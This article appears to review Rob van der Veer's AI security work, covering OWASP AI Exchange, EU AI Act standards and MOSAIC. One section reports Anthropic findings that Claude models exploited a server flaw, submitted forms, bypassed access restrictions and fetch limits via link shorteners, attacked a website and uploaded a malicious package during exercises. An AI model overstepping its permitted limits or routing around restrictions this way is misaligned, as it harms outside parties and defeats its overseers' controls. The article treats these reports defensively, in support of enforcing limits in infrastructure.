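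A separate OWASP project also moved "excessive agency" from sixth place to third in its 2026 top ten of risks for language-model applications, according to Constantin (2026) in *The hardest AI security problems...*. The term refers to the tools, credentials and permissions that a system has given a model. The ranking included data on recorded incidents for the first time, but these 6,639 incidents counted for only a quarter of the result. Practitioners' consensus made up the rest, so the rise mostly reflects what specialists worry about. Steve Wilson, who co-led the list and works for a security company, recommends read-only tools, access limited to the user's own rights and human approval for anything hard to reverse. These measures are similar to the Exchange's layers.

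In 2026 van der Veer also discussed AI as a tool for attackers and defenders on The Application Security Podcast. The episode covered the red teaming of agents, the search for vulnerabilities and how AI could "level the playing field" between the two sides. His December 2024 slides had already listed personalised phishing mails as a use of AI for attack and the detection of suspicious behaviour as a use for defence. The same slides called AI "not very good at code review", so the later topics suggest more confidence in what it can find. Better tools for finding flaws do not automatically favour defenders, who still have to repair every flaw before an attacker uses one. The podcast episode's sponsor, Corgea, sells an AI platform for finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

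### When nobody attacks the model

Zero trust is meant to cover models that go wrong without an attacker, but many of the controls assume that somebody is trying to mislead the model. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) offers a way to check whether they also help when nobody is. The company described four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models:

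- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages

Some cases involved websites of US government agencies. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

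Filters that look for an attacker's instructions are of little use when there are none. Restricted permissions would have helped with the forms, because a model that only needs to read a website should not be able to submit anything. The link shorteners are a harder case, because the model found a way around a limit that was already in place. Designers who expect only a confused or misled model may block the obvious route and leave others open. To contain a model that keeps trying to finish its task, they have to close every route, as they would against a human intruder.

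In earlier incidents, the limit existed only in the instructions. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* describes security exercises in which Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the Python package index, the kind of trap van der Veer warns programmers about when he talks about invented package names. The OWASP AI Exchange principle of enforcing limits in the infrastructure rather than in prompts applies here.

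Anthropic found that the models were always trying to solve their exercises, and considered such attacks unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when Anthropic's researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, so accurate instructions would not have reliably limited the models.

In Lisbon, van der Veer set aside what AI may do by itself. These incidents are a long way from mankind's doom, but they make that question harder to set aside. The Exchange he edits now lists "goal drift, reward hacking, runaway escalation" among the risks of agents, and none of these requires a hacker. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task by a trick instead of doing it properly. His rule of zero trust holds up better than his decision to concentrate on hacking, provided that the limits are real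 and the model can't get around them. Anthropic has since set a limit of this kind by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. That protects outside websites whatever the reason for the model's behaviour, but it also makes the tests less like real use.

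## Accepted risks, regulation and shared standards

When Anthropic cut off web access, it made its tests safer but less realistic. Van der Veer thinks organisations more often make the opposite choice. In Lisbon, he said people seem willing to take risks for the sake of AI that they would normally refuse. He considers this habit the root of many of the problems AI can cause, and gave an ordinary business use of a language model as an example.

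### Prompts on the vendor's machines

An employee might ask an application in their company's private section of a cloud to summarize a client's incident history. The application sends the request and the history to a large language model. Because the model needs expensive hardware, it runs on the vendor's machines, which also serve other customers. Encryption can protect the text in transit, but the model normally needs readable text, so the client's history ends up readable outside the company's cloud. Van der Veer said that vendors' documentation sometimes uses "private instance" to mean the company's private connection to the model, not a private copy of the model.

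Van der Veer worried more about vendors' logs than about vendors secretly training on the data, which would be far too risky for them. His concerns were where the vendor stores the logs, whether another AI reads them, and when the vendor destroys them. Vendors also need administrators who can access the system to fix problems, and an attacker could trick or blackmail one of them. A company can avoid these risks by running a small model in its own cloud, or by paying a great deal to host a large one.

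This describes the technology fairly, but it is weak evidence that people take unusual risks for AI. Online payroll services and customer databases also usually process readable data on the vendor's machines, and companies accepted that long before language models. The amount of data in a single prompt may be new, since the software may add confidential documents from all over the company. Van der Veer also said that most practitioners he met didn't know where their prompts went. They hadn't accepted a risk they didn't know about, so part of the problem he describes is ignorance, which is easier to fix than recklessness.

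Confidential computing can close part of the gap by keeping data encrypted in memory and decrypting it only inside a protected area that the machine's administrators cannot read. Before sending anything, the customer can check remotely which software is running there. Where a vendor offers this for the model itself, it protects well against the blackmailed administrator. It helps less if the approved software writes the prompt to a log, and the customer still has to trust the chip maker. Contracts that forbid training or limit storage restrict what the vendor may do with the data, but they don't prevent theft. Van der Veer's questions about logs and access are therefore still worth asking before signing. The OWASP AI Exchange now advises organisations to record who is responsible for each component, and states that customers of hosted models still have to secure their own prompts and retrieved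 data.

### The police models and the case for regulation

People often ask van der Veer whether regulation will stifle innovation. He told ITSPmagazine that it could do so in two ways. One is paperwork, because companies have to assess the risks of their systems. He called this a relatively small effort that also protects the business from costly incidents, and referred to recent research without naming it. The other is prohibition. He granted that the rules will stop some innovation, but said some of it should stop because society has come to see certain uses as wrong. He compared this with privacy law. Organisations first connected every database they could, and lawmakers stepped in when the harm to individuals became clear.

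Van der Veer gives an example from his own work for the Dutch police in the 1990s. One model predicted whether an offender, for example a juvenile, would offend again, so that the police could decide how much attention to give each person. It used facts such as age and previous offences. Ethnicity was not an input, but the frequency of offending was, and people from some ethnic groups offended more often on average. The model therefore rated members of those groups as higher risks.

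The team knew about this. Van der Veer recalled their reasoning as "okay, we have some bias, but it's indirect". They thought that without the model the police would have to hold everybody equally long. Privacy officers and lawyers examined the system and considered it a good balance between public safety and the offender's rights. Van der Veer would not build it now. When Martin asked whether the law or society had changed, van der Veer answered that values such as equal treatment may stay the same while the balance between them and safety shifts, which he called "a moral change".

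That explanation may understate what was wrong with the original model. In the podcast he said that some groups offended more often for social and neighbourhood reasons. If so, the predictions could have been accurate, and the objection is that they put a heavier burden on people because of their group. In Lisbon he said that discrimination may also have led the police to catch members of some groups more often. In that case the records were misleading and the model's forecasts reproduced past discrimination, which would have been a mistake by the standards of the 1990s too. Removing ethnicity from the inputs solves neither problem. The team would have had to compare the model's results for different groups and then decide how large a difference it could justify.

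Van der Veer told the Lisbon audience that the AI Act prohibits "individual crime prediction", but the Act's text is narrower. Article 5, as adopted in 2024, bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or on an assessment of personality traits and characteristics. It exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity. Annex III classes other police tools for assessing the risk of offending or reoffending as high-risk, so they are legal under conditions. A police force could argue that a model like his belongs in this category, since it used recorded offences and officers could make the final decision. Those conditions will not apply until 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. His refusal to build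 such a model may therefore go further than the law does.

### Writing standards in the open

Even a company that wants to follow the rules has to work out what they require in practice, and many organisations offer competing advice. Van der Veer listed guidance from OWASP, ENISA, the American institute NIST, the German agency BSI, the research organisation MITRE and the European standards body ETSI. He believes they all mean well and are trying to make things simple, but can't keep up with each other. Their terms and recommendations therefore differ, and readers have to reconcile them.

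He also argues that no single committee has all the expertise it needs. He noticed this in 2023, while working on the security requirements for the AI Act, and put out a call for experts. He wanted to hold the discussion in public and give away the result, so that any standards body could "eavesdrop" and copy what it wanted. If enough of them copied from the same source, their documents would gradually become consistent.

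The OWASP AI Exchange started in October 2022 as the AI Security and Privacy Guide and took its current name a year later. In June 2024 van der Veer said it had 150 pages and 50 experts. OWASP made it a flagship project in March 2025, and by November 2026 it had reached 383 pages. The project now claims more than 170 authors, although its contributor list has 83 people from 25 countries. Anyone can suggest changes, but the project screens prospective authors. Many contributors work for companies that sell AI security, and the guidelines forbid advertising and ask people to disclose their affiliations.

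Van der Veer arranged the liaison with CEN/CENELEC, which gives the Exchange a formal way to submit material. In Lisbon he said that the Exchange had contributed 78 pages to ISO/IEC 27090 and that CEN/CENELEC had adopted some of its content word for word. The Exchange now puts its contribution at 70 pages for ISO/IEC 27090 and another 70 for prEN 18282. These figures don't show how much of the submitted material the committees kept.

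OpenCRE takes a different approach to the disagreement and links existing standards. Each entry links to the passages in different standards that deal with the same requirement, so a reader who knows one standard can find the equivalent in another. Its chatbot answers questions from those texts and links to them. In Lisbon, Van der Veer called the chatbot a triumph but admitted that it would still make something up if asked about "cross-site woozy woozy", an attack that does not exist. The links help people navigate the standards, but they do not resolve contradictions between them.

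### From possible controls to sufficient ones

ISO/IEC 27090 appeared on 14 October 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), a catalogue entry from the Serbian standards institute. The standard is guidance intended to help organisations understand, detect and reduce threats to AI systems. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, an independent commentary, counts at least a dozen threats with about a page of advice on each, and criticises the standard for largely ignoring accidents, design flaws and insiders. Those gaps include many of the failures that zero trust toward models is meant to cover.

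prEN 18282 has a harder job because of its place in European law. If the EU publishes a standard in its Official Journal as a "harmonised" standard, a high-risk system that conforms to it counts as complying with the corresponding parts of the AI Act. Companies may choose another route, but then they have to show compliance themselves. The standard therefore has to let an assessor decide whether a company has done enough.

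Van der Veer gives the example of noise in training data. The right amount depends on the model, the data and the use, so a single number would be wrong for most systems. A system may also pass its tests and still be poisoned.

CEN and CENELEC's draft *prEN 18282* (2026) promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. It sets out ways to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve each main type of attack, and then to limit the consequences. It also requires testing, including for resistance to poisoning. But if a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify the choice in its technical documentation. The draft states that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks.

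This flexibility is sensible when techniques change so fast, but it leaves part of the hard question to the provider. Two companies could meet the same requirement with very different measures, and an assessor would have to judge their explanations. The clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, so most of the precision has to come from the clauses on individual attacks or from the providers themselves. Threats specific to generative AI get about a page, half as much as data poisoning, although the clauses on poisoning and confidentiality can also apply to language models.

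One annex of the draft standard closely follows van der Veer's Lisbon advice and his case for treating AI as software. It recommends an AI management system, good software engineering practice in AI development and the inclusion of AI in existing information security management. However, the annex is "informative", so a company can conform to the standard by meeting only the requirements, which deal with attacks on AI.

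### Slow standards and a shortcut

Formal standards take a long time. Work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and took four years. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090* attributes ISO's slowness to the effort of getting everyone involved to agree, which also makes the result generally acceptable. Van der Veer responds by keeping the Exchange continuously up to date and letting the standards bodies draw on it. This gives practitioners something current to read in the meantime, but it doesn't speed up the voting, and a published standard doesn't change until its next revision.

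The European Commission wanted the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed both dates. European Parliament Research reports that the missing standards were one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared. The German standards body DIN (2026) announced that prEN 18282 was open for public comment until 15 July 2026. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, still lists it as under development.

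To catch up, CEN and CENELEC introduced a shortcut in October 2025 that lets them publish a standard without the usual final vote if the vote at the public enquiry stage is positive. CEN and CENELEC (2025) explained that comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version. They called the measure exceptional and temporary, and pointed out that the enquiry remained open to all national members and stakeholders. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2025) reported that the two organisations had also asked for small drafting groups of experts who were already active.

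These measures save time but reduce the broad participation that van der Veer considers necessary. The Exchange lists 17 people as reviewers of the AI Act standard in summer 2026. If the shortcut applies to prEN 18282, their comments may not change the first version. The draft is also hard for outsiders to examine because DIN charges at least 149.80 euros for it, while the Exchange is free.

The EU's complaints body, the European Ombudsman, has also criticised the process. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make this work more transparent. Her request supports van der Veer's case for writing standards in the open and suggests that the official process has remained too closed, despite the liaison he arranged.

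### Another guide among many

An obvious objection to the Exchange is that a 383-page guide adds to the amount of guidance it is supposed to reduce. OWASP alone now has the Exchange, a separate generative AI project with its own top ten, and a standard for verifying AI applications. The Exchange describes itself as connecting these documents and referring readers to the others where necessary. But it also calls itself "THE source on AI security", which other organisations with their own frameworks are unlikely to accept.

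Van der Veer's more recent answer is MOSAIC, short for Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination. The group formed on 21 April 2026 at a meeting near Washington convened by the Exchange and SANS Institute. "Our job here is not to build another framework," he said in SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026). The founders, who include NIST and the Cloud Security Alliance, agreed to share their plans, use common definitions of words such as "risk" and "safety", and coordinate on GitHub. According to MOSAIC, they remain fully independent. A shared catalogue built on OpenCRE links their documents.

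This addresses the clutter better than more pages would, but it is a modest step because nobody has to change or withdraw anything. ISO/IEC and CEN/CENELEC, which publish the formal standards, are not among the founders. The evidence that clutter causes harm is also weak. SANS Institute claims that fragmentation leads to incidents and cites a survey in which 27% of organisations reported breaches linked to gaps in their teams' skills, but such gaps can have many causes besides conflicting guidance.

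In *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP*, a message to OWASP's board, van der Veer (2026) described the worst case for MOSAIC as a map of existing initiatives with a list of points to align, and the best as a busy platform that helps the field speak with "one voice". He also asked the board to hurry, because he didn't want another organisation to set up an alternative, and called this "OWASP's window of opportunity". The founding meeting was by invitation only, and participants may not reveal who said what. Membership is open to any mature initiative, but OWASP clearly has an interest in being the place where the others meet.

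The overlap between van der Veer's roles in the Exchange and in the European standard is harder to resolve. It helps outside expertise reach a committee that might otherwise miss it. But the Exchange cites its contributions to the standards as evidence that it represents a consensus. If the same people supply both texts, agreement between them is only weak evidence that either is right, and a mistake in the Exchange could end up in the standard. There are some safeguards, since the member states elected him, the national standards bodies vote on the draft, and anyone can follow changes to the Exchange on GitHub. To check his influence on prEN 18282, outsiders would also need to see which passages came from the Exchange and what the committee did with them.
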